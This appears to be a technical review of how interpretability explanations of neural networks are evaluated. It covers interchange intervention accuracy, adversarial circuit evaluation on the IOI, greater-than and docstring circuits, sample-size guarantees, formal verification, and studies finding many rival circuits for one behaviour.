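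The rule adopted in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* also excludes idle sites, since an idle site fails every swap that should change the answer. But the rule is weak, because a subset of 383 examples contains 73,153 pairs and only one of them needs to have a predicted change. The method of Li and colleagues has no such rule. On the three-bit network, it could return the five inputs on which the output is always 1 as A's best group, depending on the order in which it processes the inputs.

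A swap that should leave the answer unchanged can still fail, because copying the site will often disturb the answer if the site carries something else the network needs. But as with causal scrubbing, success on such swaps can't show that the site carries the variable. To show that, one has to report each group's IIA on only the swaps that should change the answer, or compare each group's IIA with that of an idle site. The heat maps in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* show the success rate only for swaps that change the answer, but they don't separate it by group.

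The correction is small for the outer positions. Suppose a group divided equally among the four positions has an IIA of 98%. Even if all the failures were among the 75% of swaps that should change the answer, more than 97% of those swaps would still succeed. A single-language group needs no correction, because none of its swaps should change the answer.

### Groups chosen for their success

The search picks inputs because their swaps succeeded, so a high IIA within a group is partly a result of that selection. In the extreme case, one could report a perfect score for any explanation by discarding every input whose swaps fail.

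The groups in the list experiment are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance. If 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were linked at random, the formula for the expected number of groups implies that the largest group would have only seven or eight members. Four of the ten positions would account for about 200 prompts if the questions were spread evenly. However, the formula does not detect empty success. An idle site in the language experiment would also produce groups much larger than expected by chance, because all the English-speaking cities would be linked to one another for a reason unrelated to the site.

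The classifier in step 4 is meant to show that a group follows a rule that also applies to new inputs. In the list experiment, Li and colleagues compared two classifiers. One received only the position that the question asked about and learned to accept the first three positions and the last. The prompts it selected had an IIA of 90%, and 81% of their pairs were linked. These figures are nearly equivalent, because two independent swaps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time.

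The other classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its selection reached an IIA of 98%, with links for 97% of pairs. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's activations encode the difference between the two groups. So the item's position only partly determines whether the positional explanation works.

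A comparison of the two classifiers should also account for how many prompts each accepts, since a stricter selection can raise the IIA without a better rule. The rule about positions also has an advantage that the scores do not reflect. Anyone can apply it to a list and say in advance whether the explanation should hold, whereas a weighted sum of learned features must itself be interpreted.

In the language experiment, a classifier of the same kind assigned new cities to the right group with 90% accuracy. But if the groups are English, Spanish and everything else, the classifier only has to recognise the city's language, which it could do from the activations even if the subspace that DAS found had no effect. Its accuracy shows that the boundary between the groups is stable, but not why the swaps succeed on one side of it.

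The new inputs also come from the same templates as the old ones. A rule learned from lists of ten items might not hold for lists of twenty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the dip in the middle of the U-shape deepen as they added items, so "the first three and the last" may not be the right boundary for a longer list. A fairer test would learn the rule from lists of one length and measure IIA on lists of another.

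### Inputs the network gets wrong

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and Li and colleagues both build their graphs only from inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's errors on the task don't count as failures of the explanation. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark applies the same restriction.

How much this filter leaves out depends on the network. In the logic task, GPT-2 small is right 99.7% of the time, so the filter excludes almost nothing. In the sentence task, BERT is right 88% of the time, so about one in eight new examples would be ineligible. For the LSTM, which is right only 46% of the time, more than half would be. With accuracy that low and three answers to choose from, the LSTM must also get many examples right by luck. Its 1,000 examples probably include some of these lucky guesses, and we shouldn't expect any explanation of the correct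 method to hold on them. This may be part of why its subsets are so small.

The filter also limits the graph to showing where the explanation holds among inputs that the network answers correctly. When Alpaca compared numbers with two boundaries, the IIA of the best explanation was lower on questions that the model answered wrongly, which the filter would have removed. Someone who wants to know when a network will make mistakes needs those inputs in the graph. They could add them as points in a separate colour and check whether they have links to the main group. If they do, the network is probably using the same mechanism and going wrong somewhere else; if they don't, the mechanism itself may be failing.

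## How bad is the worst input, and how many tests does it take to find out?

Instead of looking for the inputs on which an explanation holds, one can look for those on which it fails most badly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits:

- Indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small reads "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and should continue with "Tiffany".
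- Greater-than. GPT-2 small reads "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should continue with a number above 94.
- Docstring. A small four-layer transformer reads a Python function with a half-finished description, and should name the next parameter to describe.

For each task, the test pairs 1,000 bases with 1,000 sources, making a million pairs. The intact network runs on the base, then runs again with every connection outside the circuit carrying its value from the source. If the circuit alone determines the output, both runs should give the same output probabilities. KL divergence measures how far apart the probabilities are, and it is never negative, so differences on separate pairs can't cancel out in an average. The test is also stricter than most because it keeps only the connections in the circuit. Researchers often keep all outgoing connections of the selected components,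 which can make a circuit look better than it is, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out.

### Means, tails and maxima

The researchers who found these circuits had matched their sources more closely to the bases. In the IOI task, the source had the same place and object as the base and differed only in the names. In the greater-than task, it had the same event and century. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any source with any base in their main experiment and reported results for the original pairing in an appendix. The 99.9th percentile is the value that only one pair in a thousand exceeds.

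| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | free | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| IOI | original | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | original | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | original | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

If the network is almost certain of a name, a divergence of D means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about e^−D. The IOI mean of 5.15 then corresponds to a probability of 0.6%, and the maximum of 14.64 to less than one in two million. With free pairing, the means alone are high enough to show that something is wrong.

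The average hides more under the original pairing, where the maximum is 15 times the mean, than under free pairing, where it is less than three times the mean. The original pairing's mean of 0.59 corresponds to a 55% probability for the right name, which suggests a rough but usable circuit. Its maximum of 8.83 corresponds to a probability of about one in 6,800.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by citing the published explanation of the IOI circuit. Its components find names, detect which name occurs twice and suppress it. None of this depends on the place or the object, so replacing them should not hurt the circuit's performance. But the original experiments tested only how the network chooses a name when the rest of the sentence stays the same. If the circuit is meant to explain only that choice, the figures for the original pairing are the fairer test, and even there the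 IOI and docstring circuits have long tails.

### Which inputs fail?

For IOI, six of the ten worst bases involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers speculate that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The other four, including the worst, involve a basketball. In a breakdown by object, the circuit does especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but also on some other combinations of object and place. The dataset has only eight objects, so the circuit could do worse on untested ones.

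The names may matter too. In all ten of the worst pairs, someone with a man's name gives something to someone with a woman's name, and the source contains only men's names. The circuit's most likely continuation for these pairs is usually "them". In the paper's ten failures, which use the original pairing, it is always the name of the person who gave the object.

Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs use the same function, which has a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", although the base function has no such parameter. Something outside the circuit evidently carries parameter names to the output. The researchers could not confirm any other clear pattern.

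The worst greater-than cases are less serious. In each, the base has a late year, such as 1694, and the source year ends in 01. Five two-digit numbers are possible after 94, compared with 98 after 01. If a network spread its probability evenly over the possible numbers, the divergence between the two distributions would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0, without a single impossible answer. In all ten worst cases, the circuit and the network have the same most likely answer, so someone who needs only that answer would lose nothing. The high divergence reflects the circuit's greater uncertainty about the range.

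Some entries in these lists are inconsistent. One IOI pair has a divergence of 13.50, yet "Allison" is the top token for both the circuit and the network. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the top token must have a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the circuit gave "Allison" that minimum probability and the network were certain of it, the divergence would be only about 10.8. Another IOI pair and one docstring pair have the same problem. The listed outputs may come from a separate run, but the individual maxima are less reliable than the general pattern.

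Other evidence supports that pattern for IOI. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured what percentage of the network's preference for the right name the circuit recovered on each prompt. The circuit was faithful on average but not on many prompts, and several were extreme outliers. Percentages can exaggerate such outliers when the network itself has hardly any preference.

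More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found that the IOI circuit usually fails on inputs the network answers wrongly. With every component outside the circuit set to its average activation, the circuit recovers 95.6% of the average gap between the two names' scores. It chooses the same name as the network on 99.5% of the prompts the network gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The network's errors are rare, with 225 in a later test set of 26,000 prompts (0.9%), so at these rates the circuit would agree with the network on 98.8% of all prompts.

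For IOI, the difference remained when the researchers compared the errors with correct answers that the network had given by equally small margins, so close calls alone do not explain it. The researchers also restored some of the attention heads that the circuit leaves out, at 63 selected positions. The circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the errors in the later test set instead of 14.2%, and lost only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on the correct answers. Biasing the scores towards the wrong name did not work as well. The omitted heads therefore contribute to the errors, even though the average hardly changes without them.

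### How many samples does a guarantee need?

The largest divergence in a sample can only rise as the sample grows. It tells us that the true maximum is at least this high, but it sets no upper limit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore prove a guarantee for percentiles:

1. Draw n independent pairs and sort them by divergence.
2. To bound the p-th percentile, add a safety margin ε and take the value at position (p + ε)n, rounded up.
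3. Call this position k. The value is at least as high as the true percentile with probability P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p.

Suppose we want to estimate the 95th percentile of divergence with a margin of 0.01, using 1,282 sampled pairs. The margin moves us up to the 96th percentile of the sample. Since 0.96 × 1,282 is 1,230.7, we use the 1,231st value in increasing order, which leaves 51 higher ones. This value is below the true 95th percentile only if at most 51 of the sampled pairs come from the worst 5% of all pairs. We would expect 64, and the probability of 51 or fewer is just under 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that at most 5% of all pairs have a higher divergence than the 1,231st value, but we don't learn how high the divergence goes among those pairs.

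A larger margin requires fewer samples but gives a looser bound. With a margin of 0.04, 59 pairs are enough, and the bound is the largest of the 59 values. It is too low only if none of the 59 pairs falls in the worst 5%, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

The same calculation gives a rule for IIA. If an explanation fails on 1% of swaps, it passes 299 independent swaps in a row with probability 0.99^299, just under 5%. About 300 swaps without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The swaps should be ones that ought to change the answer and that DAS did not use to find the alignment.

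Even a failure rate of 1% would mean more than 50 million failures across all pairs in the benchmark arithmetic task. Random sampling is a slow way to find rare classes of inputs. If the network errs on 0.9% of IOI prompts, a random sample of 59 prompts has a 60% chance of containing no errors. If one already suspects that errors are a special case, collecting them and testing them separately takes much less work.

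### Swaps that share inputs

The rule requires independent swaps, and swaps that reuse the same few inputs are not independent. Suppose that 5% of inputs are faulty and that a swap fails whenever its base or source is faulty, so about 10% of all swaps fail. A researcher who draws 25 inputs and runs every swap between two different ones gets 600 results, twice as many as the rule requires. But there is a 28% chance (0.95^25) that none of the 25 inputs is faulty, in which case all 600 swaps succeed. If the 600 swaps were independent, it would be practically impossible for all of them to succeed.

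Drawing 600 inputs and using each once gives 300 independent swaps. A graph of all swaps among 1,000 inputs contains 999,000 results, but at most 500 swaps can be chosen from it without any two sharing an input. The other results are still useful for finding which inputs fail, but they don't justify the confidence that 999,000 independent successes would.

The million pairs with free pairing are not independent, because they combine 1,000 bases with 1,000 sources. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as 1,000 independent samples, which they regard as an underestimate. This gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. For the original pairing, they drew a million pairs independently, so the guarantee applies in full.

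### From samples to proofs

Exact correctness is much harder to establish than a low failure rate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many labelled examples it takes to rule out every alternative to the intended function. They begin with logic circuits, meaning arrangements of gates rather than subsets of a neural network. A single extra gate can recognise one pattern of input bits and force a wrong output there, without changing any other output. With 20 input bits there are 1,048,576 such faulty circuits, each wrong on a different input. One test exposes at most one of them, so ruling them all out requires testing every input. In a transformer, one extra attention head and six extra coordinates are enough to produce the same kind of error.

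These results apply to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the weights might find the extra gate. Training also might not produce such a fault, but Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found something similar when they trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some of the transformers made no errors in extensive checks but made errors on a much larger test set, often on different inputs from one another.

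One way to use the weights is to replace sampling with proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that stay close to the full network on every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search starts from the full network, removes one component at a time, and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

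Hadad and colleagues compared the proof search with a search that checks the tolerance only on sampled inputs. All circuits from the proof search stay within the tolerance throughout the region by construction. The table shows the share of circuits from the sampling search that also did, and the average number of components in the circuits from each search.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Size with sampling | Size with proof | Time with proof |
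|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the sampled circuits often lacked just a few components. The main drawback of the proved circuits is that they take longer to find, since the sampling search took less than a third of a second on average.

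Hadad and colleagues also prove a second property, which corresponds to the worst possible source. The circuit must stay within the tolerance when the components outside it take any activations that the network could produce on a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

Both guarantees hold only within the chosen region. A circuit that provably matches the network on slight variations of one photograph may still fail on another photograph. The experiments used small vision networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Nobody could use this method today to determine whether the IOI circuit fails on romantic sentences.

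*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses "certified" for a different guarantee, that the choice of components remains stable under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find them. Repeated runs with different random seeds also gave nearly identical circuits. This stability is useful to anyone who worries that a circuit is an accident of the data, but the circuit can still behave differently from the network on particular inputs.

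### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Causal scrubbing usually draws its permitted replacements at random. One of the method's developers has suggested choosing the ones that make the explanation look worst instead. If the explanation is true, none of the permitted replacements should matter, so choosing the worst ones is as fair a test as choosing at random.

Letting an adversary choose the replacements exposes both constructed examples of cancellation. The XOR model returns the first bit, and the false explanation allows any replacement of that bit. The adversary can make the bit wrong every time, which raises the average loss from 0.5 to 1. The list model adds 2 to every sum, and the false explanation treats the last number, −1 or +1, as irrelevant. For lists ending in −1, the adversary substitutes +1 and the loss rises from 2 to 4. For lists ending in +1, the adversary's best option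 is to leave the number alone, so the loss stays at 2. The average loss is now 3, so the explanation recovers 75% of the loss instead of 100%.

One objection is that the maximum loss is a poor measure of how wrong an explanation is. Suppose a more careful explanation of the list model treats the last number as irrelevant only when the first digit is 7. It is wrong about a tenth of the lists instead of all of them, but the highest loss after scrubbing is 4 in both cases. Averaging the worst loss for each input does separate the two, giving 3 for the first explanation and 2.1 for the more careful one.

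A more serious problem is that an adversary can exploit harmless noise. In the superposition example, a neuron stores two variables that interfere on 1% of inputs, and the explanation treats the interference as noise. Random scrubbing leaves the average loss at 0.04. An adversary can always take the interference from one of those inputs, which raises the loss to 4 on every input. Shuffling the labels would give a loss of only 0.40, so the explanation's recovered loss is −1,000%. On this measure, the correct explanation does far worse than the false explanation of the list model.

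A similar choice arises in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides a model's weights into subcomponents and estimates which ones matter on each input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged, so an adversary searches for combinations that change it. The paper argues that a completely unconstrained adversary would be too strict, because it would reject decompositions that we would intuitively accept. Its adversary instead looks for systematic defects, where one combination changes the output on many inputs.

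The argument rests on how people would use the result. Someone who edits a model by removing the subcomponents for biology makes one change and then runs the model on all kinds of text. If that change disrupts a single unrelated input, it does little harm, but a systematic defect could disrupt many. In the list model, the adversary could follow this rule by substituting +1 for every last number, and the average loss would again be 3. But the rule would not fix the superposition example, because interference from one bad input is enough to raise the loss on all the others.

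### Between the average and the maximum

The theory of causal abstraction offers several compromises. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) start with the strictest definition. They define the simple model's error as the largest difference between it and the detailed model across every permitted intervention and every context. A context fixes everything that comes from outside the model, as the base does in a swap. If the error is at most α, every prediction is within α of the truth.

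With probabilities for the contexts, there are two ways to relax this. One definition averages the error over contexts for each intervention, then takes the largest average. The other finds the probability of an error of at least β under each intervention, then takes the highest. This second definition suits someone who can tolerate small errors but not large ones. Later work has kept the maximum over interventions. For example, *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) uses the largest distance between the two models' predicted probability distributions.

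Beckers and colleagues also give a reason for not always taking the worst intervention. Superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest can bring the average to 70°F, but people don't intend this when they set a thermostat. They therefore let the researcher assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out an intervention, and average over these. For swaps, this means averaging over all sources that give the variable the same value, then reporting the worst of these averages across values. In the adding network, [4, 5, 6] and [8, 1, 2] would both count as ways of setting the first partial sum to 9. The result depends on the probabilities chosen, so a researcher who gives rare sources almost no weight will not see failures that occur only with those sources.

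### Worst-case scores can tie too

None of these statistics distinguishes explanation A of the three-bit network from explanation B. A claims that a site holds (a OR b), and B claims that it holds (b OR c), but the site really holds b.

| Score | A | B | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all swaps | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Lowest score of a single swap | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lowest score of a base | 75% | 75% | 100% |
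| Lowest score of a source | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Lowest score of a value of the variable | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Exchanging a and c turns A into B but leaves the network unchanged. Because of this symmetry, any statistic that depends only on how many swaps fail must be the same for both explanations. To tell them apart, one has to look at which inputs fail.

One failure brings the lowest score across individual swaps to 0%, so the lowest score across bases is more informative. At a site with no influence on the output, explanation A's average would drop only from 87.5% to 81%, but its lowest base score would drop from 75% to 25%. It would be wrong on six of the eight swaps into the base 000.

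An explanation with a higher average score can also have a lower score on its worst base. Suppose one explanation fails on every swap into one base in a thousand and is right on all other swaps, while another fails on half of the swaps into every base. The first has an IIA of 99.9% but scores 0% on its worst base, while the second scores 50% on both measures. Choosing by the worst base alone would select the second explanation, even though it does no better than chance when the answer is yes or no.

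Two explanations with no parts in common can even both score perfectly. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two input bits, x1 and x2, whose output is the XOR of six parts and always equals x2. One part computes x2 by itself. Two others compute x1 and (x1 XOR x2), and the XOR of these is also x2. The single part and the pair each match the network on all four inputs, so both circuits have a perfect average and a perfect worst case.

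## Does checking individual inputs always separate rival explanations?

Checking individual inputs breaks some ties, such as the one between explanations A and B of the three-bit network. It also exposes the false explanation of the list model, which had a perfect score. In both cases, the evidence was already in the test results but was lost in averaging.

The two circuits in the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues are harder to separate, because neither ever fails. Both get the same per-example and worst-case scores, so averaging does not hide the difference between them. The explanations can differ only in what they predict for tests that nobody has run, or in what they claim about parts of the network that the tests do not change.

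### How many perfect explanations can a network have?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such ties in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR. They looked for explanations in the two ways that researchers normally use:

- Circuit first. They ran every possible subset of neurons and connections as a network of its own, and kept those with zero error on the test data. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations.
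- Algorithm first. They took formulas for XOR built from AND, OR and NOT, and searched for neurons that carry the intermediate results with an IIA of 100%.

The first search found 85 circuits with zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula.

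They then trained many more networks on single logic gates and varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives the median number of explanations per network.

| Search | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit-first numbers are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment.

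Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also found the problem in a large network, which had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by smaller ones and was trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last four layers, with 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, contain 3,209 circuits that reproduce the output. Each circuit still does so when attached to all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits.

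### Do all these explanations really disagree?

Many of the rival explanations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In its first hidden layer, one neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A neuron in the next layer takes both as input. One interpretation labels this neuron as an OR of the two, while another labels it as a copy of NAND.

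| Inputs | NAND | NOR | Label "OR" predicts | Label "copy of NAND" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The labels give different values only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination. In these two interpretations, the output neuron also doesn't depend on the neuron whose label differs. Both therefore reduce to the same formula for XOR, but they still count as two of the 24.

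Something similar happens with the alignments. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for this network, and four had perfect alignments. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in which activation counts as 1, so one claims that a neuron holds (a OR b) and the other claims that it holds NOT (a OR b). No swap experiment could separate these two, because they predict the same result for every swap, and there is no need to separate them.

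The explanations can still disagree about location. Under either formula, the value of (a OR b) can be assigned to either of two neurons, and swaps work perfectly at both. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is strict, because a network can hold the same value in two places. The explanations conflict only if each includes the claim that its neuron is the only one that matters, and neither a perfect IIA nor a zero-error circuit tests that claim.

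### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls for stricter statistical tests of interpretability claims, gives a simple example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy X, and the output is A OR B. The output therefore always equals X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it.

To test a circuit, we set every unit outside it to 0. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all output X, so all three are right on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit discards the one with both units, which is the only complete description of the network. It also leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two units alike can choose between them.

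Changing one unit at a time does separate the circuits, because each circuit responds only to changes in its own units.

| Intervention | X | Network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

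The other four possible interventions set a unit to the value it already has, and every circuit predicts them correctly. Over all ten cases, the single-unit circuits still tie at 80%, but they now fail on different cases. The circuit with both units predicts all ten correctly.

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 has the same effect as copying A from a source where X is 1, so these tests are ordinary swaps. If we only copied values from sources where X is 0 into bases where X is 1, the output would never change, and we might conclude that neither unit does anything. In a network that computes A AND B, copying from sources where X is 1 into bases where X is 0 would have no effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out this dependence on direction in larger networks, so it is safer to run swaps both ways.

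*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves more generally that if some explanation gets everything right, adding tests can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Choosing the tests is difficult, though. We knew to change units A and B, but in a trained network, a redundant pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which swap will expose it.

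### A swap can succeed for the wrong reason

The interventions that separate the circuits in this example create states that never occur in normal operation. A and B both copy X, so no input makes one of them 1 and the other 0. This is harmless here because we know how the output depends on A and B. But in a trained network, an unusual state could activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so a swap could succeed without showing how the network normally works.

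Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about this problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate such dormant pathways and lead to an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. An invented network with three units shows how far the problem can go:

- h1 equals X, but nothing reads it.
- h2 is 0 on every input, although the output would respond if it changed.
- h3 equals X, and normally determines the answer.

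The network answers 1 if h3 + 3·h2 is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone claims that X is stored in the direction that gives h1 and h2 equal weight. Copying this direction from a source with value X′ adds half of X′ − X to both h1 and h2. If X is 0 and X′ is 1, h2 becomes 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the answer changes to 1. If X is 1 and X′ is 0, h2 becomes −0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the answer changes to 0. When X and X′ are equal, nothing changes.

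All four swaps come out as predicted, so the false explanation has an IIA of 100%, the same as the true explanation that h3 holds X. Looking at single swaps doesn't separate the two explanations, because every success of the false one comes from h2, which contributes nothing on real inputs.

Two further checks expose it. The first compares the state after the swap with normal states. On real inputs, (h1, h2) is (0, 0) or (1, 0), but the swap produces (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5). The second copies h1 and h2 completely, which gives them a pair of values that does occur on real inputs, and the answer stays the same. If the two units supplied X to the rest of the network, copying both units in full should work at least as well as copying one direction.

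Wu and colleagues replied to the warning in 2024, arguing in part that explanations found with DAS still let people predict and manipulate a network. This is also true of the invented network, where intervening on the direction reliably switches the answer. The direction is therefore useful for controlling the output, but it will mislead someone who wants to know how the network gets its answer when nobody intervenes.

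### Two studies that seem to disagree

Researchers have also found many circuits for one behaviour in language models. Two studies from 2026 seem to draw opposite conclusions about what the differences between these circuits mean.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, a model reads a list of words in which the same series of five words appears twice, and it has to repeat the word that followed the series the first time. The researchers kept the search method the same and varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times for each model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

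In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of the connections found in either. Circuits from the same band shared just 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands in every model. The differences had little effect on performance. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits raised accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the circuits implement the same computation.

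These results are averages, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compares individual examples. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of the examples.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. He studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, varying seven of the analyst's choices rather than the words. These included the search objective, the method for ablating everything outside the circuit, the evaluation metric and the threshold that sets the circuit's size. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations he ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

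Half the pairs of these circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. They produced the same result, right or wrong, on only 60% of individual examples. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as error consistency, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable and presents this as an answer to the argument of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

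| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying from a repeated series | Indirect object identification |
| What varied | Word frequency, sample of prompts | Seven analytic choices |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561 |
| Shared connections | 37% to 76% (means between bands) | 4% (median) |
| Same verdict on an example | 78% to 93% | 60% |
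| Same verdict expected by chance | About 79% to 92% | About 60% |

### Do the results conflict?

The last row removes most of the apparent conflict over individual examples. For the four larger Pythia models, the circuits' average accuracy on their own band is between 88% and 96%. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits with 88% accuracy would agree on about 79% of examples, and two with 96% accuracy would agree on about 92%. The observed agreement of 78% to 93% is therefore about what we would expect from accurate circuits with unrelated errors, and does not show that they fail on the same examples. This comparison is only approximate because the published range doesn't pair each model's agreement with its accuracy.

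The κ of 0.015 is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it looks. About a third of Mahale's circuits contain only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Accuracy rises with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between two names would give about 50%. If circuits' outputs are effectively random, they won't agree beyond chance, regardless of how the full model works.

The largest circuits are more informative. Each is right on about 95% of examples, and they agree on about 92%, compared with the 90.5% expected by chance, so their errors are nearly unrelated. But two circuits that are each right on 95% of examples must both be right on at least 90% of them, and κ does not measure how they reach those answers. They might use the same mechanism and fail on different examples because each has lost different connections.

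Circuit size also explains part of the low overlap. The collection includes 2,492 circuits with 10 connections and 2,067 with 10,000. Pairs with one of each make up 18% of all pairs, and such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its connections, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

Circuit size also affects the written accounts. The two most common accounts place the behaviour in early layers and in late layers. Accounts differ for 73% of all pairs of circuits, but for only 27% of pairs of the same size. For random circuits of matching size, the figure is 42%. The search therefore does find something real about the model, but analysts who agreed on circuit size would still contradict each other in about a quarter of cases.

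*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found large differences in function when it varied the method. Mahale used search methods based on edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested a method from this family as a check. With circuits of the same size, its main method reached 92% accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model, while the gradient-based method reached 15%. In the largest model, the accuracies were 88% and 2%. The researchers also varied the ablation. When they set activations outside the circuit to zero instead of taking them from other inputs, the accuracy of the circuits in the three largest models fell almost to chance.

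The two studies are therefore compatible. With a fixed method, changing the words leads to different circuits that perform about equally well on one another's inputs, while changing the method leads to circuits that perform very differently. Of Mahale's seven choices, sampling other prompts made the smallest difference, which fits the finding from the Pythia models. Neither study shows how often circuits that give the same correct answers compute them in different ways.

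### Several mechanisms, or one that was weakly tested?

Two circuits can perform well on each other's inputs even when they describe different pathways. In the network with output A OR B, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are both right on all inputs, so they would pass any test of transfer, although each leaves out one of the network's two pathways.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a control that uses small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The model either copies a word from the prompt or recalls an answer from training. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their connections, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The paper's tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that produce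 different answers, but the control doesn't cover two mechanisms that always produce the same answer.

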